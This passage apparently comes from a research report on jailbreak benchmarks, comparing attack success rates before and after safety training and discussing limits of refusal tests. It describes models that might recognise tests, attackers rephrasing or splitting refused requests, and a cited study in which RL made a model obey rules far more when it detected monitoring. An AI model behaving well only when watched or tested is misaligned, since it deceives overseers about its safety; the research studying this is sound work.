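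| JailbreakBench | 100 | 63.0% | 2.0% | 97% | 5.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 250 | 50.0% | 12.4% | 75% | 42.8% |
| WildChat | 370 | 41.6% | 11.6% | 72% | 24.9% |

Training removed nearly all failures on the two benchmarks of direct requests and almost three quarters of those on real users' prompts. That is substantial transfer, but the trained model still failed on almost 12 in 100 real prompts, compared with about one in 100 on StrongREJECT. Testing only on StrongREJECT would therefore have underestimated failures on real prompts. The ordinary chat model shows a similar gap, so STAR-1's narrow training set is not the only cause. Real prompts may be harder, or the judge's ratings may differ from people's more often on them.

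Even the WildChat test doesn't measure how often people determined to misuse a model would succeed. It sends each prompt once, while a person who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, split it into parts or try another model. Estimating their success rate would require data on whole series of attempts.

### Recognising a test

A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. Stock phrases and near copies could make old benchmark prompts easy to tell from ordinary use. A model that refused only such prompts would still have a low ASR, so a low ASR doesn't show that a model refuses harmful requests in general. Researchers can look for signs of recognition in the reasoning trace or ask the model whether it thinks it is being tested, but a model may react to a cue without mentioning it.

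Refusal tests also cover only one part of a model's behavior. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 a strong goal of helping as many people as possible, then used RL to reward it for following company rules that conflicted with this goal. They found almost no sign that the model thought it was in a test, but it could check a file to see whether anyone was monitoring the session. During RL, the gap between its obedience with and without monitoring grew from 1–18 to 43–95 percentage points across three agent tasks. Yet the researchers found no significant loss of safety at any stage of training.
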